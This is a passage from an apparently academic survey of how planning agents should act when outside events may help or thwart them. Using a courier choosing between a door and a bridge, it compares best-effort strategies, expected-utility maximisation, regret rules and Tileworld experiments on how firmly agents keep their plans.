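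The courier robot may also wait ten rounds, or even a million, before it starts on the door, and its strategy is still best-effort. Starting at once does not beat waiting ten rounds, because there is an environment in which only the delay works. There, the door slams shut forever if the robot tries it in the first round, but opens if the robot has waited ten rounds first. This is possible because the environment may respond to what the robot did, as in step 4 of the proof.

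An assumption about the environment can exclude some of these strategies. If the door can't slam forever on a courier that keeps trying, the courier can guarantee its arrival, so only strategies that guarantee it remain best-effort. If the courier assumes instead that the bridge never collapses, but allows for a door that slams forever, it has to cross the bridge sooner or later:

| Strategy | Best-effort under the rules alone | If the door can't slam forever | If the bridge never collapses |
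|---|---|---|---|
| Try the door forever | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cross the bridge at once | Yes | No | Yes |
| Try the door forty times, then cross | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wait ten rounds, then try the door forever | Yes | Yes | No |
| Try the door once, then wait forever | No | No | No |
| Drive into the ditch | No | No | No |

Neither assumption excludes a finite delay, because a courier that waits first and then does the right thing still arrives.

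The one-in-a-billion landslide left the courier without a strong cyclic plan, but it doesn't affect a best-effort planner. The starting history is still pending, and trying the door is still a best-effort strategy.

### Assumptions have to restrict the environment

A planner that looks for a guarantee can move the assumption into the goal and solve for "if the assumption holds, the agent reaches its goal". Aminof and colleagues use an example from *Star Wars* to show that this shortcut fails for best-effort strategies.

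The droid C-3PO is a prisoner who has to load boxes onto a ship. He can load at most 30 kilograms per time step. His captors will dismantle him if he stops while boxes are waiting, or if any are left when the ship departs. He also knows that if he sees Luke Skywalker, he will be rescued two steps later. His goal is to avoid being dismantled until then. He can't guarantee this, because he doesn't control the boxes, the ship or Luke. With a best-effort strategy under these assumptions, he keeps loading whenever there is something to load, the ship isn't leaving and he hasn't yet seen Luke.

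Suppose the planner moves the assumptions into the goal. The comparison then includes environments that break the rules. In one of them, 40 kilograms are waiting. If C-3PO loads nothing, his captors break their own rules and let him off. If he loads anything, the ship leaves at once and they dismantle him. Here, loading nothing satisfies the conditional statement because the assumption is false, and loading something doesn't. So no strategy that starts by loading dominates one that starts by refusing to. The planner could return a "best-effort" strategy that gets C-3PO dismantled in every environment that follows the rules.

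The same problem would arise with the courier's ditch. In an impossible environment, a courier that chose the ditch might be carried to B, while the door would slam or the bridge would collapse on any courier that chose one of those. Choosing the ditch is therefore a mistake only if the comparison excludes such environments.

### Permission to delay

A definition of rational behaviour that lets the courier wait a million rounds seems too lenient. A deadline limits the delay but doesn't remove it. If the courier has to arrive within ten rounds, it may still wait for nine and try the door in the tenth, because an environment could open the door only then.

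In practice, planners tend to avoid such delays. For goals that the agent has to achieve in finite time, Aminof and colleagues suggest breadth-first search, which finds a shortest helpful course of events. For the courier, such a course never starts with waiting. A policy that depends only on the current state can't wait temporarily either. If it waits in one round, it is in the same state in the next and waits forever, which the test excludes. The courier's only best-effort policies of this kind are to try the door forever and to cross the bridge at once. But the definition itself still counts a long delay as no worse.

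The definition allows delay because the environments it covers include one that rewards delay. Including that environment may be right if a person stands behind the door, since a doorkeeper might let in a courier that waited politely. It is less plausible if the door depends on the wind.

Suppose a hidden timetable fixes the rounds in which the door would open, regardless of what the courier has done before, and the bridge is either sound or rotten throughout. Waiting then has no possible benefit. A courier that tries the door in every round arrives in every case where one that waits first does, and it also arrives if the door would open only in the first round.

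In the bridge example, trying the door once and then crossing dominates crossing at once, because the courier still arrives if the bridge is sound and also arrives if the door opens at the first attempt. Trying twice and then crossing is better still, and each further attempt improves the strategy again. The only strategy that no other dominates is to try the door in every round forever. Any other strategy doesn't try the door in some round, and it fails if the bridge is rotten and the door would have opened only in that round.

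With a limit of ten rounds, two undominated strategies remain. The courier can try the door ten times, or try it nine times and cross the bridge in the last round. Many people would consider these the two sensible options, and the courier can find them without using probabilities.

However, the methods above can't use this assumption directly. It concerns what would have happened if the courier had acted differently, so it isn't a condition on individual courses of events. Any single journey under the courier's rules is consistent with some timetable. Under this assumption, the future is already a fact, which the agent just doesn't know, so the comparison is again across possibilities for unknown facts, as in the ranking of Shapiro and colleagues.

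*Synthesizing Good-Enough Strategies for LTLf Specifications* (2021) uses a related standard that also takes the environment's moves as given. A strategy is good enough if it achieves the goal for every sequence of environment moves for which some sequence of agent moves would have achieved it. If the courier had only the door and had to commit to a move before each round, the only good-enough strategy would be to try the door every round, so the standard excludes delay. With the bridge available, no strategy is good enough, because a courier that ever crosses fails if the bridge is rotten and the door would have opened only later, and one that never crosses fails if the bridge is sound and the door stays shut.

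### When every strategy loses to another

Dominance can also rule out every strategy if the agent can't see everything that happens. Suppose the bridge is the only way to B and will collapse if the courier crosses before a crew has repaired it. The courier never learns whether the crew has finished. Crossing in round *n* succeeds if the crew finished before then. Crossing in round *n* + 1 succeeds in all the same cases, and also if the crew finished in round *n*. Each crossing time is therefore dominated by the next, and waiting forever is dominated by all of them because it never succeeds. A courier that kept switching to a better strategy would never cross.

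The proof of the history test doesn't apply here. It requires an environment in which the bridge holds in round *n* and collapses in round *n* + 1 if the courier waits, but a repaired bridge stays repaired. If the courier could see the bridge, it would wait for the repair and then cross.

In *Admissibility in Games with Imperfect Information*, Brenguier, Pauly and colleagues (2017) show that when players don't see everything, admissible strategies are guaranteed to exist only for goals that are closed sets. Roughly, a closed goal, such as never falling into the ditch, is one that a player can fail only at a definite moment. Reaching B isn't closed, because a courier that waits forever fails at no particular moment. A deadline would make the goal closed. If the courier had to cross within a hundred rounds, it would do best to cross in the last one.

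The same paper says that a rational player should favour admissible strategies because any other is suboptimal. The courier without a deadline can't follow this advice, because every strategy it could choose can be improved on. Dominance doesn't determine how long a wait is enough either.

### Help that may never come

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* describes best-effort strategies as increasing the agent's chances in a friendly environment, in contrast to methods that prepare for the worst case. How much an agent may rely on a friendly environment depends on whether it can succeed without one.

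In the blocks world of SR-APL, an agent could put the blue block on the green one and wait for a stranger to take it off again. Suppose the stranger takes turns with the agent and can only move blocks back onto the table. The agent can then guarantee both towers by putting green on red and blue on yellow, since each tower only has to stand at some point. Putting blue on green gives up this guarantee, so it isn't best-effort, although SR-APL's check on plans allows this gamble.

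If the stranger can also stack blocks, it can put the yellow block on the blue one after the agent has built the green tower. Putting blue on green is then best-effort again, because the agent has no guarantee to give up and the stranger might help. Building the more important tower first seems more sensible, but neither choice dominates the other.

### More than one assumption or goal

Using several assumptions at once is one way to make the standard more selective. *Synthesizing Best-effort Strategies under Multiple Environment Specifications* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2021) studies strategies for an agent with more than one description of its environment. The same group had earlier distinguished an expected environment from an exceptional one.

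Suppose a landslide may bury the door but leave the bridge standing. The courier's designer could combine a narrow assumption, that no landslide happens and the door doesn't slam forever, with a broad one that includes only the rules. Under the narrow assumption, a best-effort courier has to keep trying the door, so it can't risk crossing the bridge. Under the broad one, it can't wait forever at a buried door, so if the landslide comes, it has to cross the bridge eventually. The courier can meet both requirements by trying the door and crossing the bridge only after a landslide.

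This works because the narrow assumption is a special case of the broad one. Two assumptions may have no common solution if neither is a special case of the other. Suppose one assumption is that the door can't slam forever and the other is that the bridge never collapses. A best-effort courier must never cross the bridge under the first assumption but must eventually cross it under the second.

A designer can also divide the goal into a series of increasingly demanding objectives, as *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) does. At every point, the agent has to guarantee as many of them as it can, including any that it can guarantee only because the environment has helped, and keep open the possibility of achieving more with further help. Suppose the courier carries one parcel for a depot on its own side of the river and another for B. It can guarantee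 the depot delivery, so it must make that delivery before risking the bridge. Afterwards, the door and the bridge are both acceptable again.

If another agent causes the outside events, knowing its goals can help predict them. Brenguier, Raskin and Sassolas (2013), in *The Complexity of Admissibility in Omega-Regular Games*, study which strategies remain when every player discards dominated strategies, then those that become dominated as a result, and so on. Suppose a doorkeeper wants the courier to reach B and only the weather affects the bridge. Slamming the door on a courier trying to get in is dominated for the doorkeeper, because opening it achieves his goal at once. Once the courier rules out that the doorkeeper will do this, trying the door guarantees that it reaches B, and taking the bridge is no longer best-effort. This reasoning requires the courier to know what the doorkeeper wants,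 and it doesn't help predict the weather.

### Indifference to likelihood

None of these refinements makes the comparison depend on how likely events are. A bridge that holds once in a million crossings passes the same test as a door that opens nine times out of ten. A designer who uses both a narrow and a broad assumption can treat a landslide as exceptional, but must classify every possible event as either exceptional or not.

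*Admissibility in Concurrent Games* (Basset, Geeraerts and colleagues, 2017) uses probability in a limited way. Players move at the same time and may choose at random, and a strategy counts as successful against an opponent if it wins with probability 1. Suppose two doors lead to B, and in each round a guard blocks one of them while the courier tries one. If the courier follows a fixed sequence, some guard will block the door it tries every time. If it tosses a coin in each round, it has an even chance each time and eventually gets through with probability 1, whatever the guard does. Randomising therefore dominates every fixed sequence. Basset and colleagues prove that admissible strategies always exist in such games. But their comparison does not distinguish a strategy that wins with probability 0.99 against some opponent from one that never wins against that opponent.

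Aminof and colleagues deliberately leave out likelihood. They note that methods based on probabilities and rewards also always produce a strategy, but they assume that the designer has only a logical description of what the environment can do. A courier with only that description has no basis for preferring the door to the bridge, so it would be wrong to criticise its choice using odds it couldn't know.

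However, a courier at the door does gather information. After the door has slammed forty times, the history is still pending, so trying the door again and crossing the bridge are both best-effort, as they were before the first attempt.

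## Maximising expected utility over outside events

If the courier knew how likely the door was to open and the bridge to hold, it would have a reason to prefer one to the other. Many decision theorists would say that this removes the puzzle about outside events. They hold that a rational agent chooses the option with the best prospects given its beliefs. An agent that chooses the bridge on this basis has not acted irrationally if the bridge then collapses, because the collapse was bad luck.

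They measure prospects by expected utility, where utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, gives the usual definition for an action *A*:

EV(A) = Σ U(O) · prob(O/A)

The sum covers every possible outcome *O*. U(O) is the utility of that outcome, and prob(O/A) is its probability if the agent does *A*. If arriving in B has utility 1 and every other outcome has utility 0, the courier's expected utility is the probability that it arrives.

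The main argument for maximising expected utility comes from theorems by von Neumann and Morgenstern and by Savage. *Decision Theory, the Situation Calculus, and Conditional Plans* (Poole, 1998) explains that an agent whose preferences meet certain reasonable conditions will choose actions that maximise its expected utility. One such condition is that if the agent prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, it also prefers *A* to *C*. The agent doesn't have to calculate anything, as long as its choices fit some set of probabilities and utilities.

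This is also a kind of coherence, this time between preferences. The theorems don't require the agent's beliefs to be accurate, so a courier that was 95% sure the ditch led to B could rationally drive into it.

### Outside events in a Markov decision process

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) describes this kind of planning as a search for plans with high expected utility instead of plans that guarantee a goal. Its model is the Markov decision process, which specifies the probability of each next state given the current state and the agent's action. These probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached the current state, so the state has to include any history that matters, such as the number of attempts at the rusting door. The agent takes an action at every stage, even if it is to do nothing, so fair turns are part of the model.

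A modeller can include outside events in two ways. In an implicit-event model, the probabilities of an action's outcomes already include the effects of outside events. For example, a single probability that the courier's door slams can cover wind, draughts and careless doorkeepers. In an explicit-event model, the modeller describes each event separately, giving its probability in each state, its effects, and a rule for combining it with the agent's action.

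In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, an office robot moves from room to room, and mail arrives with probability 0.2 in any round that starts without mail. If an event occurs in state *s* with probability p(s), and then leads to a different state *s′* with probability P(s, s′), it moves the system from *s* to *s′* with probability p(s) · P(s, s′). With probability 1 − p(s), the event doesn't occur and the state stays the same. If a round starts without mail and the robot moves before mail can arrive, the robot ends up in the next room, and the probability is 0.2 that mail is waiting and 0.8 that there is none.

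If the robot tries to pick up mail in the same round that it arrives, the order of the two events matters. If the mail comes first, the robot gets it, and otherwise the mail stays in the box. Sometimes neither order gives the right result. If the robot lifts one side of a table with a glass of water on it, the water spills, as it does if somebody else lifts the other side. If both lift at once, the glass stays upright, so the modeller has to specify the combined effect separately.

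The bell that caused trouble for Khan's proofs causes none in this model, because an event can occur without changing the state. Probabilities also give the agent in the blocks world a reason to build one tower before the other. Suppose the stranger ruins the green tower with probability 0.1 at each chance and never interferes with the blue one. If the agent builds the green tower first, the stranger has two chances, so the tower gets built with probability 0.9² = 0.81. If the agent builds it second, the stranger has four chances, and the probability falls to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

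### Nature's choices in the situation calculus

Poole adds probabilities to the situation calculus by having situations record only the agent's own actions, not outside events. The agent therefore always knows which situation it is in, but may not know what is true there. That also depends on choices made by nature, which are independent of each other and have fixed probabilities. Deterministic rules specify what follows from these choices.

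A courier plans to try the door four times and then cross the bridge. Five outside events affect this plan, one for each attempt and one for the bridge, and each has two possible results. A possible world fixes all five results, so there are 2⁵ = 32 worlds. The plan's expected utility is its average utility over these worlds, weighted by their probabilities.

A possible world determines what would be true after any sequence of actions the agent might perform. An environment strategy, as defined earlier, contains the same information. Dominance compares plans across all environment strategies without weighting the strategies, whereas Poole assigns them probabilities. If there are finitely many worlds, each with positive probability, no plan can dominate one with the highest probability of success. A plan that dominated it would succeed in all the same worlds and at least one more, so its probability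 of success would be higher.

Excluding outside events from the history also avoids the difficulty with Khan's definition of carrying out a plan. A ringing bell adds nothing to the situation, so it does not affect the plan.

### The courier with five rounds

Suppose the door slams with probability 0.9 at each attempt, the bridge holds with probability 0.8, and the courier has five rounds to reach B. It can find its best plan by working backwards from the last round. With one round left, the bridge is clearly better. With two rounds left, it can try the door and still cross the bridge if the door slams, which gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. The same calculation works for the earlier rounds:

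| Rounds left | Try the door, then continue as well as possible | Cross the bridge now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The best plan is therefore to try the door four times and then cross the bridge. It fails only if the door slams four times and the bridge then collapses, which has probability 0.9⁴ × 0.2, or about 0.13. A courier that used all five rounds on the door would fail with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

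If we assume a hidden timetable, ruling out dominated options also left two: spend every round on the door, or save the last round for the bridge. Which of these has the higher expected utility depends on the probabilities of the outside events.

The best plan also depends on the utilities. Poole points out that a robot that fails to pick up a key can try again, but one that falls down the stairs may need replacing. Suppose that being stranded has utility −*L*, while still being at the door after five rounds has utility 0. In the last round, the bridge then has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2*L* and the door 0.1. If *L* is greater than 3.5, the courier should try the door in all five rounds, although it will probably not arrive. Poole notes that an optimal plan may have no chance of reaching the best outcome if trying for it is too risky.

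### The courier without a deadline

If the courier has unlimited time and keeps trying the door, it succeeds with probability 1, after ten attempts on average. However, a courier that waits a million rounds before it starts trying also succeeds with probability 1. If utility depends only on arrival, maximising expected utility therefore permits the same delays as the definition of best-effort strategies.

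Researchers often exclude such delays by discounting, which means valuing a reward less the later it comes. Suppose each round of delay multiplies the value of arriving by γ, a number below 1. Trying the door until it opens is then worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9γ), and crossing at once is worth 0.8. The door is better if γ is above about 0.972, so the courier should cross at once if a round of delay reduces the value of arriving by more than about 2.8%. Waiting before doing either is always worse.

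These calculations assume that the courier knows the door's chance of opening, so forty failed attempts would not affect its choice. Suppose instead that the courier initially thinks there is an even chance that the door is welded shut, and that an unwelded door opens with probability 0.1 at each attempt. After forty failed attempts, the courier should assign a probability of only about 0.015 to the door still working.

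If this courier has unlimited time and delay carries no penalty, it has no best plan. Trying the door *n* times and then crossing succeeds with probability 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ. Each additional attempt raises this probability towards 0.9, but a courier that never crosses succeeds with probability only 0.5, because it needs the door not to be welded.

If each attempt reduces utility even slightly, there is a best plan. One more attempt before crossing makes a difference only if the door works and opens this time, and the bridge would have collapsed. If the door works with probability *q*, the attempt therefore adds *q* × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02*q* to the probability of success. Suppose each attempt reduces utility by 0.001, where arriving is worth 1. The courier should then keep trying as long as *q* is above 0.05, and cross after 28 slams, well before the fortieth round.

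### Where the probabilities come from

So far, the probabilities have been given. Poole argues that an agent should use probabilities for all its uncertainty, including ignorance and the effects of simplifying the model. He treats a probability as a measure of what the agent believes. Since the agent has to act, it will act on some probabilities anyway, so it may as well use the most reasonable ones.

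Klassen (2021), in *Representing Plausible Beliefs about States, Actions, and Processes*, is more doubtful, noting that relevant data may not exist and that people may find it hard to put numbers on their own degrees of belief.

If the courier only cares about arriving, it doesn't need exact probabilities to choose the best plan. With five rounds, it should try the door before crossing if the door has any chance of opening and the bridge has any chance of collapsing. In the last round, it only needs to know which of the two is more likely to let it through.

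The exact probabilities matter more when the courier has to decide how long to keep trying. If it was 99.9% sure at the start that the door worked, it would still be about 94% sure after forty slams. A courier that started at 50% would be down to 1.5%. Both have updated correctly on the same evidence, but if each attempt loses them the same small amount of utility, the first should keep trying and the second should cross. Each can work out what to do by maximising expected utility, but that doesn't determine which initial belief was better.

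### Worst cases and regret

Some decision rules don't need probabilities. Maximin, for example, selects the strategy with the best worst case. If arriving counts as 1 and not arriving as 0, each of the courier's strategies has a worst case of 0, because the door may slam shut every time and the bridge may collapse. Maximin therefore ranks the ditch equal to the door.

Minimax regret compares a strategy's result in each environment with the best result any alternative would have had there. It then recommends the strategy whose largest shortfall is smallest. In three possible environments, the regrets are:

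| Environment | Try the door forever | Cross the bridge at once | Drive into the ditch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door always slams and the bridge holds | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The door opens and the bridge collapses | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The door always slams and the bridge collapses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest regret is 1 for all three strategies, so this rule doesn't distinguish the door from the ditch either, although dominance excludes the ditch. The ditch does badly in more environments, but the rule depends only on the largest regret.

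Letting the courier choose at random helps a little. With one round left, tossing a fair coin to choose between the door and the bridge has a largest expected regret of 1/2, compared with 1 for the ditch. But the rule would recommend the same toss even if the bridge held only once in a million crossings.

Finer utilities also help only partly. If being stranded is worse than still being at the door, both rules rank the door above the ditch. But they rank the door equal to waiting forever, because both options leave the courier where it started in the worst case and have a largest regret of 1.

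### Plausible and implausible environments

Klassen's own proposal uses more information than these rules but less than probabilities would provide. An agent in his system believes whatever is true in the most plausible situations that fit its observations. The modeller marks certain conditions as abnormal, and situations with fewer abnormalities count as more plausible. For example, an agent that tries to pick up a cup and finds its hand empty first concludes that its grip failed. If it then sees that the cup is no longer on the table, it turns to the next most plausible explanation, that somebody took the cup.

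Klassen describes the environment with a program, which may behave differently under abnormal conditions. In his restaurant example, the waiter normally greets the customer and serves whatever they order. Under an abnormal condition, the waiter gives an odd greeting and brings a random dish. The customer at first believes that they know how to get lasagne, which is to order it. A normal greeting confirms this belief, and the odd greeting makes the customer give it up.

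To know how to reach a goal, an agent must have a particular policy that it believes will succeed whatever the environment's program allows. Every policy it believes will succeed must also actually succeed, since otherwise it might choose one that fails. An agent can therefore believe that it knows how to reach a goal when it doesn't.

The environment's program has priority, so the agent acts only when the program is waiting. If a program allowed a bell to ring at any time, the bell would ring on every turn and the agent would never act. To give the agent fair turns, the modeller has to write a program that pauses, as the waiter does until the customer orders.

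If a designer marked the collapse of the courier's bridge as abnormal, the courier would believe that it could reach B by crossing. If only rotten bridges creaked, a creak would make the courier give up this belief. This is an advantage over Singh's suggestion of considering only models in which conditions are normal, because a courier whose model left out the collapse could not explain the creak.

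However, the courier would believe that both crossing at once and trying the door four times first would get it to B, because both plans end at a bridge that it expects to hold. Klassen's definition of knowing how therefore gives the courier no reason to choose the plan with probability 0.87 over the one with 0.80. Poole similarly points out that a planner that ignores unlikely outcomes would never have a driver put on a seat belt, because it assumes that there won't be an accident. Trying the door first is a similar precaution, because it is useful only if the bridge would have collapsed.

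### Small worlds and unforeseen events

Savage's theory works best for what he called small worlds. Pollock describes these as worlds in which an agent can make each decision independently of the others. The courier's world is small in another way, since it contains only four actions and the events its designer thought of. If the designer didn't think of a landslide, the model has no state for it, so the courier can't give it a probability.

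Since Poole wants probabilities to cover the modeller's simplifications too, a designer could add an outcome, "something else happens". But the courier also needs to know what this outcome would do. Suppose there is a probability *h* after each slam that something unforeseen strands the courier before its next turn. This has the same effect on its choice as discounting. The courier should keep trying the door if *h* is below about 2.8% and cross at once if it is higher, so its choice depends on the probability of a danger that nobody has identified.

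An unforeseen event could also help. If workers might arrive to reinforce the bridge, the courier would have a reason to wait. We can't distinguish this case from the landslide using a single probability for "something else".

The agent could add landslides to its model after seeing one. To do so, it has to build a new model and choose new probabilities for it, because ordinary updating only changes the probabilities of possibilities the model already contains. The rule of maximising expected utility doesn't specify how to do either.

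### Pollock's argument against optimal plans

Pollock argues that even an agent with all the probabilities it needs will usually have no optimal plan. He first argues that agents have to choose plans instead of single actions. Suppose a truck can carry a ton of gold and a ton of silver together, at some risk to its springs, or carry them in two separate trips. Carrying both loads together may be better than carrying only the gold or only the silver. Making both separate trips may be better still, but the agent will see this only if it evaluates the two trips together.

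Plans raise a new problem, because an agent can always extend them. Pollock's office robot can deliver a document to either of two offices, and the first is easier to reach. Delivering to the second office and then recharging the battery may be worth more than just delivering to the first. But delivering to the first office and then recharging is better still, and the robot could keep adding useful errands to either plan. For any plan of limited scope, another plan almost always has a higher expected value. If rationality required an agent to choose the best plan, it would be irrational to adopt any of them.

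One could object that the comparison is unfair because the robot can recharge after either delivery. Pollock replies that a ban on combining unrelated errands would also rule out the plan to carry the gold and the silver on separate trips.

Another option is to compare only universal plans, which specify what the agent will do in every situation for the rest of its existence and so cannot be extended. But an agent that distinguishes just 300 yes-or-no properties faces 2³⁰⁰ possible situations, or about 10⁹⁰. Pollock compares this with an estimated 10⁷⁸ elementary particles in the universe. He reports that Savage also considered universal plans and rejected them because the world is too complex.

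Boutilier and colleagues would answer that real problems have structure, which lets a planner treat many states alike. Pollock accepts that this may work for a mail-delivery robot, but not for a rover exploring an unknown planet. If a planner solves only a small part of the rover's problem, its solution may no longer be optimal once it considers more goals and actions.

His alternative, "locally global planning", starts from the agent's master plan, which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. A change *C* to the master plan *M* is rational if it raises the expected value:

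EV(M with C) − EV(M) > 0

The agent keeps looking for improvements, and when it has to act, it follows the best master plan it has found so far. A courier with five rounds might begin with a plan to cross the bridge at once, worth 0.80. Adding one attempt at the door raises this to 0.82, and adding more raises it to 0.87. Replacing the crossing with a fifth attempt would lower it to 0.41, so the courier keeps the 0.87 plan, which is optimal, without having compared every alternative.

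Pollock's rule does worse for the courier that has unlimited time and suspects that the door is welded. Whenever the courier is about to cross, making one more attempt first raises its expected value slightly. If it makes every change the rule permits, it never crosses, and it succeeds with probability 0.5 instead of nearly 0.9.

Pollock distinguishes his proposal from satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for accepting any plan that meets a set standard. He objects that a satisficing agent would keep its plan even after finding a better one. At the welded door, keeping the plan is an advantage. A courier satisfied with a probability of 0.89 could plan 22 attempts followed by the bridge, and would do well as long as it kept to that plan.

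### Judging rationality by results

Success on a single journey is weak evidence of good planning. With five rounds, the courier with the best plan fails 13% of the time, and a courier who tries only the door succeeds 41% of the time. If each makes one separate journey, the chance that only the worse planner arrives is about 5%. Over many journeys, the better plan should succeed more often, as long as outside events depend only on what the couriers do.

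Events may also be linked to an agent's choice without resulting from it. In *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, Pollock (2003) discusses an example by Robert Stalnaker in which a gene makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers are more likely to have the gene, so not smoking has the higher expected value under the formula given earlier. But refraining doesn't change a person's genes. Causal decision theorists therefore keep the probability of the gene fixed when they compare the two actions, which gives smoking the higher expected value for anyone who enjoys it.

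In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. Causal decision theorists recommend taking both boxes, because the agent's choice can no longer change what is in them. Yet agents who take only the closed box usually end up richer. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who defended taking both boxes in 1978, concluded that this wealth doesn't show that those agents chose well, because a good predictor can richly reward irrationality.

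In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call a decision problem fair if the agent's results depend only on what it does or would do, and not on the reasoning behind it. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense because the predictor rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares think results are a good test of a decision theory in fair problems.

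A decision problem is "fair" in the decision theorists' sense if couriers that behave identically at the door have the same chances, which is different from having fair turns or fair outcomes. A doorkeeper who permanently shuts the door on every courier violates fair outcomes, but the problem is fair because he treats them all alike. Another doorkeeper might inspect each courier's program and open the door half the time for those that maximise expected utility, but only a tenth of the time for the rest. Both kinds of courier would eventually get through with probability 1, so outcomes would be fair. But the decision problem would be unfair, because the two kinds would have different chances on each attempt even if they behaved identically at the door.

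## Experiments on how firmly to keep a plan in a changing world

The courier can calculate expected utilities for as long as it likes, because nothing happens in its world between rounds. Most agents don't have this advantage. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) allow in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that an agent with unlimited computing power might work out the best available action at every moment. But a real agent needs time to do this, and the longer it deliberates, the more likely the world is to change and make its assumptions false.

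The philosopher Michael Bratman concluded that it is rational for a limited agent to keep its intentions without constantly reviewing them. It should filter out new options that conflict with its plans before spending time on them, unless an option looks important enough at first glance to override the filter. Such an agent will sometimes miss an option it would have preferred. Filtering benefits the agent only if the time it saves is worth more than the options it misses, which researchers can test by experiment.

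### A grid with disappearing holes

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presented a simulation for such experiments. An agent moves around a grid, avoiding obstacles and pushing tiles into holes, and earns a score for each hole it fills. Objects appear and disappear while the agent is planning and moving, so a hole may vanish before the agent reaches it, or a better one may open nearby.

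In the Tileworld, the experimenter sets how often the world changes and how much the holes differ in difficulty and reward. In a real application, these features tend to change together, which makes it hard to tell which of them affects the agent's performance. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack describes the Tileworld as intentionally artificial and says that its designers gave up realism, at least in the short run, to gain this control.

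Van Zee and Icard used a later version of Tileworld to study when agents should reconsider their plans. They point out that this version is a Markov decision process, so in principle it has an optimal policy. But holes may disappear while the agent is working out that policy.

### Bold and cautious agents

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compares agents in a simplified Tileworld, where an agent fills a hole just by reaching it. The agents differed in boldness, the number of steps an agent carries out before it reconsiders its plan. A cautious agent reconsiders after every step, while a fully bold one finishes its plan first. Boldness differs from the commitment strategies that Georgeff studied with Rao, which determine what an agent must believe before it may drop an intention.

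Kinny and Georgeff measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score it could have obtained. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, and how long planning took.

How firmly an agent should keep its plan depends on both how long planning takes and how quickly the world changes. Suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes two. A bold agent plans once and arrives after 12 units. A cautious agent that plans before every step needs 30, so if the hole lasts for 20 units, only the bold agent fills it. If planning takes just 0.1 units, the bold agent needs 10.1 units and the cautious one 11, so being bold saves little time. If the hole disappears after the third step, the bold agent still walks the other seven, whereas the cautious agent can turn to another hole immediately.

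In the experiments, bold agents did better than cautious ones except when the world changed quickly and planning took little time.

Pollack repeated the comparison in a more complicated Tileworld. Tiles and holes now had shapes, and the agent earned more for matching them. It could carry several tiles at once, but a heavier load used more fuel, and it had to visit a station to refuel. She added these features because the original agent had only one kind of goal and very little to deliberate about.

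Her main experiment combined 14 degrees of commitment with 11 rates of change. Each combination had 51 trials, and each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time the agent needs to move one unit of distance. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered its options before completing its plan, while the least committed one stopped to assess every change it noticed.

The most committed agent was more effective on average at every rate of change, although Pollack notes that the difference was not enormous. She tested its significance with the *t* statistic, which compares a difference with the random variation in the results. In the slowest world, *t* was only 1.1, too low to rule out chance. It rose to 7.0 at a rate of 20 and fell to 0.7 at the fastest rate, 60. In the slowest world, scores varied a lot because an agent could sometimes complete every task. In the fastest, both agents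 failed at nearly everything, so their scores differed little.

The size of the advantage also rose, peaked and fell. Pollack explains this by two effects that grow with the rate of change. The agent has less time to respond, so time spent reasoning does more harm, which favours commitment. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so it loses more by ignoring a good opportunity. This explanation fits the curve, but the experiment varied only commitment and the rate of change, so it doesn't test the two effects separately.

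Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, Pollack found no rate of change at which caution was better. The results need not conflict, since she did not vary how long planning took in this experiment. She also found that, beyond a certain point, more commitment did not improve an agent's results and less commitment did not worsen them.

### Average scores and single decisions

These experiments support Bratman's claim that a limited agent can do better by not reviewing its plans all the time. They also show that the best degree of commitment depends on the environment.

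A policy that earns a high average score in the Tileworld might accept risks that the courier should avoid. Over 80,000 ticks, a Tileworld agent can miss one hole and make up for it with others. The courier makes only one journey, and if the bridge collapses, no later success compensates for it. It would therefore be a mistake to define a rational agent as one with the highest average score.

An average score also depends on facts the agent may not know. Suppose two identical agents have seen the same events so far, but one is in a world that is about to start changing faster. They will make the same choices for the same reasons but get different scores, and the one with the lower score is no less rational.

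An experiment can rank only the policies it includes. All the agents described so far had a fixed degree of commitment, which their designer chose in advance.

### Deciding when to reconsider

Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, let the agent decide during the run whether to reconsider its intentions. Ideally, an agent would deliberate exactly when doing so would change them, and act the rest of the time. But it usually can't know whether deliberation would change anything until it has deliberated.

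Schut and Wooldridge therefore use an estimate, based on a method by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that treats deliberation as one more action with a utility of its own. The agent's default is to take the next step of its current plan. It estimates how much better its next action would be if it deliberated first, and subtracts the cost of the time this would take:

value of deliberating = expected improvement − cost of time

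If the result is positive, the agent deliberates. Otherwise it takes the next step.

Suppose an agent loses 0.2 points in time by deliberating and would gain 5 points by finding a better plan. If there is a 10% chance that the world has changed enough for a better plan to exist, deliberating gains the agent 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 points on average, so it should deliberate. If the chance is 2%, the average gain is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 points, so it should keep following its plan. The same agent will therefore shift from bold to cautious as the world changes more often.

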